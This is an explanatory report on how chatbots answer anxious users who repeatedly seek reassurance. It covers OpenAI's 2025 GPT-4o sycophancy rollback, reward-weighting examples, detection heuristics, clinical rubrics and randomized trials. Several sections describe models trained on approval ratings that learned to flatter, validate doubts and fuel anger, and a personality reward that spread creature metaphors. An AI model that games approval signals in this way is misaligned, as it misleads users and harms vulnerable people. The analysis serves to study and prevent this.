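The best-known case of training on user ratings going wrong in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

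OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Its longer account of May 2 described a combination of changes to memory, data freshness and the use of feedback, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check."

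A small invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs predictor gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the predictor has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

honest: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w
flattering: 0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.8 × w.

The honest answer gets the higher combined reward when the weight w is below about 0.44. Above that, the flattering answer does, although the individual reward scores for both answers stay the same. A developer who gradually raises w might see little change in the model's answers at first and then a large one.

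OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs data. The ratings probably contributed, but the size of their effect isn't public. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

OpenAI had warning signs before the release. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they weren't checking for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. The automated evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

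The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, and the update had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked, but it wasn't independent evidence that the model was better for people. Lambert also wonders whether the new model might have been a better assistant in most conversations and bad mainly for personal reflection and debate. In that case, even an accurate average would have favored the new model.

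In the first account, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." In the second, it mostly promised better testing. It would let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests looked good, add sycophancy tests to the process, let some users opt in to try models early, and give testers' impressions more weight. These changes would have helped in April. But someone who depends on a chatbot for reassurance might be satisfied with it for years, so long-term satisfaction is not the same as a good outcome.

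### OpenAI's rewards since then

OpenAI scored its next major model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and made those scores part of the reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies became 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users.

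These are large reductions. The result on the fixed test is weaker evidence if OpenAI used the same definition of sycophancy for the reward and the test, since a model usually improves on what it is trained on. The measurements on real traffic are stronger evidence, but they count only what OpenAI classifies as sycophantic, which might not include a true answer to a repeated question.

OpenAI continued to use user reactions in GPT-5. They help train its router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower, more deliberate one answers each message. The training signals include which answers users prefer and when they switch models. This is a more limited use of approval than rewarding the answers themselves.

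In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how it responds to people in distress. The company reported 65 to 80 percent fewer responses that fell short of the behavior it wanted. This approach starts from clinicians' judgment of a good reply, so it is a more promising way to address repeated reassurance than user ratings, provided that the clinicians look at more than one conversation with the same user.

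A reward can cause problems without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to the reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which happened to favor metaphors about such creatures. The personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common with the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common without them at nearly the same rate, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's answers as training examples.

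The simulated therapy chatbot behaved badly only with a small group of users, while the goblins spread beyond the small group where they started. A reward that suits a few users can therefore do harm by changing how the model treats them or by affecting its answers to everyone. If anxious users' ratings trained a chatbot to reassure, people with ordinary worries might get more reassurance too.

In its investigation, OpenAI also compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words and checked which ones each reward scored higher. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76 percent of the datasets. A company could run the same test for reassurance, but it would need trained coders or a well-tested AI grader to identify it, whereas OpenAI could search for a word. OpenAI first measured the goblins in November 2025 but removed the reward only after it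 released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, even though the goblins were easy to spot. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it showed the same pattern.

### A flaw in the signal or a mistake in using it

One conclusion from these cases is that any reward based on approval will teach a model to win approval by whatever means work. Williams and colleagues take this view. They blame imperfect feedback rather than their training method, and they got similar results with a simpler method that learned only from the best-rated conversations. They expect stronger training methods to make the problem worse, because those methods are better at finding whatever pleases the user.

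The other conclusion is that OpenAI made an ordinary mistake by giving a useful signal too much weight and releasing the model without the right test. Lambert calls it a simple error of training and evaluation, though he says in the same post that tuning models to people's preferences will never be a fully solved problem. Later events give this view some support. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later cut sycophancy sharply by penalizing it. At Meta, the lighter weight on hearts increased them by 10 percent without causing the repeated goodbyes.

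Nie and colleagues also found that restraint helps when training on a preference model built from annotators' choices. One version of their model won an unusually high 70.7 percent of comparisons with its predecessor on users' conversations, as judged by the preference model, but the depth of real users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning that training has gone too far. Such a rule guards against a reward that no longer predicts what users do, but not against answers that users like and that are bad for them.

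The view that the error is fixable seems mostly right for flattery and bad advice, because another reward can oppose them. A grader can detect a poor business plan or a user's mistake. In the example of the two weights, the honest answer led by 0.4 on the primary reward, and the thumbs ratings had to overcome that lead. With repeated reassurance, there may be no lead to overcome. Suppose a reassuring reply and a supportive one are both accurate, kind and safe, so the primary reward gives each of them 1.0. The thumbs ratings then determine which scores higher at any weight above zero. Lowering the weight weakens the push toward reassurance but doesn't change its direction.

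So an approval signal could pass every test that OpenAI added after April 2025 and still train a model to reassure too much. Preventing this requires a reward that scores reassurance and a good supportive reply differently when the user repeats a question, and reweighting the existing rewards cannot do this. This conclusion depends on anxious users preferring reassurance to a good supportive reply, which nobody has yet shown.

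### Testing the training step

A developer can find out how its own user ratings affect a model by training several models that differ only in the weight given to the approval signal, as Han and colleagues did. Each of their runs used 256 high-end chips for a day or two, which a large company can afford. The developer can then test for reassurance without involving anxious users, by comparing the models' replies to prepared conversations.

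Half of the conversations should contain a first request for reassurance and half a repeated one, with the earlier exchanges or memory notes included. Coders who don't know which model wrote a reply then mark whether it reassures. If reassurance on repeated requests rises from 60 to 70 percent as the weight on approval increases, about 350 conversations per model will usually be enough to detect it. If the rate is just as high with no weight on approval, something else is causing the reassurance.

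The earlier replies in those conversations should be chosen carefully, because models copy their own previous replies. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model so that it couldn't favor them, but the average number of emojis in the chatbot's replies still more than doubled during training because the chatbot was imitating those already in the conversation. A chatbot that has reassured someone five times may also do so a sixth time regardless of the reward, so the test should include some conversations in which the earlier replies were supportive.

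To look for targeting, the developer can give the model each conversation twice and change only the notes about the user, as Williams and colleagues did with the restaurant owner. One set of notes might say that the user worries a lot about health and often thanks the chatbot for reassuring them, while the other says that the user likes to think things over alone. Some difference in the replies may be appropriate, since a good chatbot might offer an anxious user more support. The warning sign is that the model reassures the anxious user more when requests are repeated, and that this gap widens as training puts more weight on approval.

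## Recognizing repeated reassurance seeking and answering it

Developers who want to reward different answers to a first question and a repeated one have to tell the two apart and decide what makes a good answer to the repeated one. Therapists have long helped families do both. The evidence about chatbots is newer and more limited, and much of it comes from anecdotal reports by users and clinicians.

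### Chatbots as a source of reassurance

Of the 100 Reddit posts that Barkhuff read, 31 described compulsions involving AI. People asked it for reassurance, confessed to it or had it make decisions for them. Many wanted to know how to stop, but one wrote that reassurance from AI always got them out of a spiral. One user reported that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, while another reported that it had encouraged their compulsions.

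Working alone, Barkhuff selected the posts that a search ranked as most relevant and coded them. People who asked a chatbot once, felt better and moved on had little reason to post. The posts are therefore useful for describing the problem but provide almost no evidence of how common it is.

The teaching case from SODP, about a 17-year-old who fears skin cancer, resembles the mole example. He had improved over a year of therapy and then relapsed. For two months, he had been secretly sending an AI photos of marks on his skin. The answers were medically reasonable, but the relief was brief, and each new mark set off more checking. The case doesn't show whether the AI caused the relapse or whether he turned to it because he was already getting worse.

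A survey at a German outpatient clinic, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, found more chatbot use among patients with anxiety disorders, who were also more likely to say it had helped them in a crisis. The researchers caution that patients may feel helped without benefiting, and they leave open whether the chatbots reinforce reassurance seeking. A survey by the psychologist Logan Smith (*OCD, Suicide, AI*) examines whether people with OCD who seek reassurance from AI have worse symptoms. Even if it finds that they do, it would not show whether the reassurance seeking or the worse symptoms came first.

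*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* reports the best test of the chatbots themselves. A language model played users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, such as OCD or depression, and one of six aims, such as getting reassurance. It talked to nine chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns, and an AI judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. Replies to users with OCD scored lowest among the five vulnerabilities, and replies to users seeking reassurance scored lowest among the six aims.

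This is only limited comfort, because the top of that scale is clearly harmful behavior, and a kind, accurate sixth reassurance might score very low on it. When the researchers analyzed 13 kinds of risk together, the conversations with OCD users leaned toward dependence, avoidance and reassurance. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, also warns that these were stress tests, not estimates of ordinary use. The chatbots were models from 2024 and 2025 without memory, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of models from late 2026.

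### How a chatbot differs from a relative

A relative who has answered the same question five times may sigh, go to bed or say that they have already answered it. Friars and Flynn (2025), two doctors at a Dublin mental health service, point out in their letter *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* that chatbots give none of these cues that "enough is enough". They offer no data, but anyone who has used a chatbot late at night will have noticed the difference.

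Chatbots are also more specific than most other sources. One of Barkhuff's posters said that Google gives reassurance too, but ChatGPT gets into the details. Chatbots are private as well. Another poster, who had moved their questions to ChatGPT, guessed that friends mistook this for getting better. Karr cites a study suggesting that people seek reassurance from others when they want emotional support, and from the internet when they feel ashamed or fear judgment. The people who might have noticed the problem may therefore hear less about it.

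*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) proposes that the harm of reassurance depends on how quickly an answer comes, how completely it settles the doubt, how closely it fits the fear, how hard it is to get and how often the person can get it. By this account, a friend who answered every question instantly and with total confidence would do the same harm as a chatbot. A chatbot that hedged would do less harm, although people with OCD also tend to ask more when an answer doesn't sound certain enough.

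Researchers could test the theory's prediction that the urge to ask returns sooner after reassurance from a chatbot than after a matching answer from a person. Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet shown that a chatbot's reassurance interferes with learning.

### Signs of a loop

Zaboski and colleagues suggest asking people how they know when to stop using a chatbot. Someone drafting an email stops when the email is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right, and that feeling may not last. The amount of use is a poor guide, since a person can use a chatbot all day at work without having this problem. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, Torous advises clinicians to ask whether patients keep returning to the same topics and how they feel afterward.

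A chatbot can look for some signs of repeated reassurance seeking in what users write. An app maker's site, ocd.app, describes people who change a detail and ask again, ask for a percentage, or start a new chat to see whether the answer stays the same. Each sign can also have an ordinary explanation.

| Sign | Where it appears | Ordinary explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demand for a guarantee or a percentage | A single message | The user has a decision to make and wants to know the odds |
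| The same fear in different words | One chat, or several | The first answer was unclear |
| A new "what if" after every answer | One chat | The details really do matter |
| A return within hours, with nothing changed | Usually several chats | The user has lost the earlier answer |
| Relief that didn't last | Only where the user mentions it | The symptom itself is still there |

No single sign is enough, since even asking twice is fairly normal. The case for a loop becomes strong when several signs coincide.

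These signs are more practical to rely on than a diagnosis. Barkhuff cites a report that up to 75 percent of OCD cases in the United States go undiagnosed, which means many people with the disorder couldn't tell a chatbot they have it. Even the boy in the SODP case, who had been in treatment for two years, hadn't recognized his questions to the AI as a compulsion.

### What single messages miss and memory adds

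Only the first sign in the table is visible in a single message. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that safety tests should follow a conversation turn by turn. They describe an OpenAI test that used conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave desirable answers less often as the conversations grew longer, which a test of opening messages would not have shown.

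A 40-turn conversation may be the wrong kind of test for repeated reassurance seeking. The user asking about a mole might open ten separate chats in a week, each with one question and one good answer. A test of this pattern has to include the earlier chats and their dates.

A chatbot with memory could briefly record what the user feared in each exchange, what facts they gave, and what answer they got and when. When the user asks another question, it could check whether the fear is the same, whether any facts are new, and how long the last answer reassured them.

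A system has to match questions by the fear behind them, not by their wording or even the object they ask about. The boy in the SODP case asked about a different mark each time, so a system that looked for repeated questions about one mark would have missed him. Yet a new mark is also new information, especially for someone whose father had skin cancer. A reasonable reply might address the new mark once and suggest one proper skin check by a doctor instead of judging every photo.

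Memory has drawbacks. One of Barkhuff's posters had been confessing to ChatGPT, then panicked on realizing that the conversations weren't private and that they could no longer delete them. A record of questions and dates is safer than a label such as "anxious user", because a model trained on approval could learn to give people with that label whatever they reward. The record also misses any questions the user asks another chatbot, so neither chatbot has the full count.

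### Most alarms will be false

Suppose that 2 percent of users are in a reassurance loop. The figure is invented, though close to the 2.3 percent of Americans who, according to Barkhuff, have OCD at some point in their lives. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 percent of users in a loop (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users, the results would be:

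| | In a loop | Not in a loop | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the detector's 670 alarms, or 27 percent, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 5 percent of people who are not in a loop, but they so outnumber the people who are that most of the alarms are false.

The detector therefore flags about 2.7 users by mistake for each one it flags correctly. If the chatbot responds to all of them the same way, it does more good than harm only if the benefit to each correctly flagged user is more than 2.7 times the harm to each wrongly flagged one. A refusal would probably fail that test because some of the wrongly flagged users have a real medical question. A gentle reply that leaves room for new information could pass it easily.

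Alarms are more reliable when the detector is used only on people who are more likely to be in a loop. Perhaps 20 percent of users who have asked about the same fear three times in a day are in one. Out of 1,000 such users, the same detector would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 40, so 82 percent of its alarms would be right. It would not act on the first two requests, but this matters little if early answers are mostly harmless.

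There is a case for chatbot responses that get firmer as evidence of reassurance seeking builds up. Barkhuff suggests that chatbots might decline to answer questions that users ask repeatedly, or pause interactions that have lasted for hours. *Unsupervised AI chatbot use may unintentionally reinforce psychiatric symptoms* (Dolan, 2026) reports a softer proposal from the psychologist Javad Abbasi Jondani, in which the chatbot would detect repetitive questions and gently suggest human contact or professional help. The softer response is the better default as long as most detected cases are false alarms.

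### The first, third and tenth request

For the user with the small, even, unchanging mole, the three kinds of reply might look like this.

| Request | Reassuring | Refusing | Supportive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | "From what you describe, cancer is very unlikely. See a doctor if it grows, changes shape or color, or bleeds." | "I can't give medical advice." | "Not knowing is hard, and I think you can cope with it." |
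| Third, the same evening | "It's still very unlikely. The itch you mention doesn't change that." | "You have already asked me this." | "It sounds as if the worry came back even though you had an answer. If something new has happened, tell me. If not, I'd rather help you get through this evening than go over the mole again." |
| Tenth, four days later | "You're fine. I promise it isn't cancer." | "I will not discuss this any further." | "We've been over this many times this week, and the relief never seems to last. I won't judge the mole again unless something has changed, but I'm happy to keep talking. Would you consider telling a doctor or therapist about the worry itself?" |

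At the first request, the reassuring reply is clearly the best, because it gives the user information they don't yet have.

The third request is the hardest to answer. If the user mentions an itch for the first time, the chatbot should address that new fact first. If nothing is new, the supportive reply is better for someone in a loop of reassurance seeking, but a user who simply forgot the earlier answer may find it odd. As a compromise, the chatbot can refer to the first answer without repeating it. This still provides a little reassurance, but that seems acceptable because the chatbot could easily be wrong that the user is in a loop.

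Asking an anxious person "Has the mole changed?" encourages them to go and look, even though the question sounds sensible. Saying "If something new has happened, tell me" lets them report anything new without sending them to check.

By the tenth time a user asks whether a mole is cancer, a reassuring reply has become false as well as unhelpful. A chatbot can't rule out cancer from a description, and a user who keeps pressing for certainty pushes it toward claims that nobody could support. In a supportive reply, the chatbot now firmly declines to promise that the mole is harmless, offers to keep talking, and points out the repeated requests for reassurance without diagnosing OCD.

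The chatbot could also suggest a delay. Karr has clients set a timer when they want to ask for reassurance, starting at five minutes and gradually increasing it. Other therapy techniques transfer less well. Karr also teaches people to answer an obsession with "maybe that will happen, maybe not", which can help a patient who has learned the reason for it but would alarm a stranger who has asked a chatbot about cancer.

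A user can agree in advance to go without reassurance by writing standing instructions that tell the chatbot not to give it. Zaboski and colleagues see this only as a supplement to treatment, because models follow such instructions imperfectly and a distressed person can open a new session without them. They also warn that testing whether the instructions still work can itself become a compulsion.

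### Danger signs, crises and coldness

A chatbot must never overlook a danger sign because the user has asked for reassurance many times before. If a user who keeps asking about a mole says the tenth time that it has started to bleed, the chatbot should advise them to see a doctor, just as it would have the first time. A model trained to stop reassuring users who repeat a question may treat the bleeding as one more "what if", so developers should test conversations in which a real symptom follows many unfounded worries.

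Some people who ask for reassurance are in crisis. One of Barkhuff's posters wrote of needing it because they might otherwise hurt themselves. A chatbot has to ask about that person's safety first, and answering with a remark about tolerating uncertainty would be badly wrong. But frightening thoughts are not always a sign of intent. People with OCD can have unwanted thoughts of harm that horrify them, and Zaboski and colleagues advise clinicians to assess these separately from suicidal thinking. If a chatbot treats every such thought as an emergency, it may confirm the person's fear of being dangerous. When it can't tell whether a thought reflects intent, asking directly is safer than guessing.

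A cold response can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare a chatbot's abrupt refusal to a therapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite research in which patients did worse when therapy ended prematurely, and note that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt a caller's recovery. This evidence is indirect, since patients may leave therapy because it isn't working, and Morrin and colleagues say it doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. But a scolding from the chatbot may lead someone who already feels ashamed to hide the problem better. The boy in the SODP case felt guilty about asking an AI behind his parents' backs and ashamed of relying on it at all.

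### From a clinical standard to a reward

A developer can turn such a standard into a training reward by writing it as a rubric, a set of criteria with points attached. Clinicians draft the criteria, and an AI grader reads each reply together with the earlier exchanges and scores it. That score becomes one of the reward signals. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the audit with nine chatbots, includes such a scale for reassurance and avoidance. A chatbot scores 1 if it balances validation with gentle encouragement to face the fear or seek help, and 10 if it strongly and repeatedly feeds the pattern.

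Weilnhammer and colleagues built their scale to audit chatbots talking to simulated users who all had a vulnerability or, in a control group, none. A training rubric for everyone also has to penalize withholding a good answer, or the model could earn full marks by never reassuring anybody. It might look like this:

| Situation | Points for | Points off for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request, or a new fact | An accurate answer, with advice on when to see a doctor | Withholding information the user needs |
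| Same fear, nothing new | Acknowledging the distress, expressing confidence and staying in the conversation | Settling the question again, scolding or breaking off |
| Danger sign or crisis | Acting on it at once | Treating it as more reassurance seeking |

Such a rubric can determine whether a reassuring reply or a supportive one scores higher when both earn the same primary reward. Suppose the thumbs predictor, with a weight of 0.1, gives the reassuring reply 0.8 and the supportive one 0.5. The reassuring reply then leads by 0.03. If the rubric gives the reassuring reply 0.3 and the supportive one 0.9 when the question is a repeat, any rubric weight above 0.05 puts the supportive reply ahead.

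The audit offers some evidence that correcting one reply can improve later ones. The researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more for concerning behavior, replaced it with a safer one and let the chatbot continue. Its next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation. The effect is modest, and probably few of these conversations were about reassurance, since replies to requests for reassurance scored low. Still, the result suggests that a rubric should pay particular attention to the third request, before the chatbot has a long record of its own reassurance to imitate.

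Graders also make errors. When 27 clinicians rated exchanges from the audit for concerning behavior, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the AI judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge was about as reliable as another clinician, but a model trained on its scores would learn from a standard that clinicians apply inconsistently. Scores also depend on which AI plays the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 when Anthropic's models filled both roles and 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 did. Developers should therefore test the finished model with clinicians and with a different grader from the one that trained it. They should also check for stock phrases, because a model can earn points by adding "I know you can handle this" to every reply.

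Developers' published principles offer similar guidance. Claude's Constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, and says Claude should care whether someone who relies on it for emotional support has other support too. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance to its Model Spec that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the chatbot. An AI grader can apply such principles as it would a rubric, but they are too general to settle the mole user's case on their own. The user might well say on a calm afternoon that ten answers in a week were too many, but would still want an eleventh at midnight.

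A detailed rubric can settle how to respond only by assuming that the clinicians' theory is right. The evidence that relief is brief is stronger than the evidence that reassurance prolongs anxiety, and the trials of SPACE tested supportive responses from parents, not from software. If the theory is wrong for chatbots, a model could score perfectly while denying people harmless comfort. Developers couldn't detect this mistake from the transcripts, because two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, as Morrin and colleagues point out, and a user who stops asking may have calmed down, given up or gone to another chatbot. Before relying on the rubric, a developer has to find out whether people who get high-scoring replies are less anxious in the following days and weeks.

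## Measuring how users fare after the conversation

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to none, and checked on them days or weeks later. In most of these trials, ordinary chatbots made little lasting difference to mental health, while some chatbots built for treatment reduced anxiety. No trial appears to have counted how often people sought the same reassurance, so we don't know whether the mole user would be better off with a supportive reply than with being told "very unlikely" a tenth time, but a similar trial could test this.

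Random assignment matters because anxious people already use chatbots differently. The University of Florida's *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52 percent higher odds of screening positive for anxiety, but the survey can't show whether the answers made them anxious or the anxiety led them to ask.

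### Trials of ordinary chatbots

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group on a combined measure of well-being (by 0.09). Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of them said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but they were no better off than the control group. The gap was 0.02, with a margin of error from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

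People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. The same was true in the hobby group, though, so people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take suggestions and to feel better. A company that looked only at users who took its chatbot's advice could easily mistake this difference for a benefit of the advice.

In every group, about 6 to 8 percent of people got clearly worse on the trial's two-question screens for anxiety and depression. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, we can't tell how many would have got worse without one. The trial also tested only a single conversation, which is very different from asking for reassurance every hour.

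Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly, with jokes, claims of emotion and signs of wanting a relationship. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the four weeks, people became sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot later.

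After four weeks, emotional health was the same with friendly and cold versions of the AI, to within 0.05 standard deviations. The measure combined anxiety with depression and general well-being, so it could hide a change in anxiety alone. The half of participants who discussed personal and emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than the half who debated government policy. But they fared about as well as a separate group who talked to the AI only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations mainly failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harming it.

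*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those assigned free conversation (an estimated effect of 0.03) but slightly less dependent on the chatbot (−0.06). Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but people chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Anxiety was not one of the four main outcomes.

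All of Fang and colleagues' participants used a chatbot, so we can't tell how they would have fared without one. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no AI in their three-week trial. The sycophantic chatbot had a small effect on social satisfaction (0.20 standard deviations), and people's mood and time with others were about the same as with the neutral chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (an effect of −0.10), and the reduction remained two weeks after people went back to AI (−0.16). These people used AI mostly for productivity, so the effect probably has little to do with reassurance. But it does suggest that trials that only compare chatbots with one another can miss effects they all share.

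Two other trials found no benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative AI chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a full year.

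### Trials that found a benefit

The most encouraging results come from chatbots built for mental health. Shoshani (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, found improvements in anxiety, depression, well-being and life satisfaction among distressed university students. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that, among 995 students, those with the chatbot scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety after 12 weeks than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on a waiting list. The two differences are almost identical, so group therapy apparently did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes the chatbot's advantage over it less impressive. The chatbot is also backed by a human support team, which, according to a news release on EurekAlert!, is available around the clock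 and steps in when the system detects acute distress.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 31 percent among people with generalized anxiety who used the chatbot Therabot. That figure includes any improvement they would have had without the chatbot.

Two other trials found no significant effect on anxiety. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave half of 486 students a well-being app for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app did improve positive mood by 0.33 standard deviations and reduce loneliness. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and owns shares in it. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy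 chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. They found no significant differences in depression either, but had only 185 people in three groups.

Reviews that pool such trials disagree about whether the chatbots reduce anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined eight trials with 1,161 people and found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* found a reduction of 0.28 standard deviations in trials where the control group got no real alternative, and 0.18 where it got one. The gap could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if some of the benefit comes from getting any help at all.

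Most of these chatbots teach skills or lead people through exercises. Their trials show that a chatbot can reduce anxiety and that a trial can detect the reduction within about three months. They don't show how ordinary answers to worried users' questions affect those users' anxiety.

### Choosing an outcome

A company that wants to know whether its answers help anxious users has several things it could measure.

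| Outcome | What it adds | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom scale | Allows comparison with trials of therapy | A general anxiety scale may miss worry about a single mole |
| Daily functioning | Shows whether worry is costing the user sleep, work or time with others | Many other things affect it |
| Frequency of asking | Measures the behavior at issue | It falls if the user hides the habit or switches to another chatbot |
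| Regret | Gives the user's own later judgment | Users may not notice a harm, or may repeat what they have read about reassurance |
| Life satisfaction | Covers what matters to the user beyond anxiety | It may change too slowly for a short trial to detect |
| Return visits | Costs nothing to collect | They can rise whether the chatbot helps or harms |

Symptoms are the best main outcome because the clinical theory is about anxiety. For users who worry about illness, a short health anxiety questionnaire can measure them. How often users ask for reassurance would be a poor main outcome, since a chatbot could reduce it by rudely refusing to answer, but it is still worth measuring alongside symptoms. If users ask less often and are also less anxious, the policy is probably working as intended, but if they are just as anxious, they may have given up on the chatbot.

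Studies should also measure functioning, because someone can keep worrying and still get back to work. Van Swearingen, Hull and Sarma (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, tracked functioning over four weeks among users of Ash, a mental health chatbot. They compared users with their own earlier scores, which can't separate the chatbot's effect from the recovery that people who signed up at a bad time might have made anyway.

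Survey questions about regret need to specify what users might regret. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI over five days how much they regretted disclosing information to it. That question is useful for studying privacy, but someone could be comfortable with what they disclosed and still wish they had asked for reassurance less often. For reassurance, a better question might be, "Looking back over the past two weeks, would you rather the chatbot had answered your worry more often, less often or about as often as it did?"

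The chatbot's logs can't show most of these outcomes. In *Can I Trust My Body?*, the panic symptoms or the search for help could continue after a conversation with ChatGPT ended.

### Why return visits mislead

Return visits are tempting because every company already has the data, but a count of visits doesn't show why people came back.

The number of visits, high or low, doesn't by itself show how a user is faring. Two users might each open a chatbot 12 times in a month, one for help with 12 different things and the other to ask about the same mole each time. The topics they raise distinguish these two users, but topic isn't always enough to tell who is doing well. A third user might also bring up a mole 12 times because the chatbot is coaching them to wait longer before each check, and that user may be getting better.

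Heavier chatbot use correlated with better outcomes in one trial and worse outcomes in another. Shoshani found that students who felt a stronger bond with the chatbot engaged with it more and improved more. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier. Neither study randomized the amount of use, so neither correlation shows whether heavier use helps or harms.

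Using a chatbot can make people want to return. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI, but even those who had wanted a human became more willing to choose AI next time. Similarly, in a trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23 percent of people grew more attached to an AI over the four weeks while liking it less.

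A company can learn more from data on visits if it also asks a sample of users each week how often they sought reassurance about their worry from any source, including people, search engines and other chatbots.

### A trial of two ways of answering

The most direct test would randomly assign users to one of two response policies. Under the first, the chatbot reassures the user each time, as long as that is accurate. Under the second, it answers the first question just as fully, then gives supportive replies when the user repeats the question without new information. Both policies respond to danger signs the same way. The trial has to randomize people rather than individual messages because the supposed harm builds up over weeks. The chatbot also needs memory in both groups so it can recognize repeated questions.

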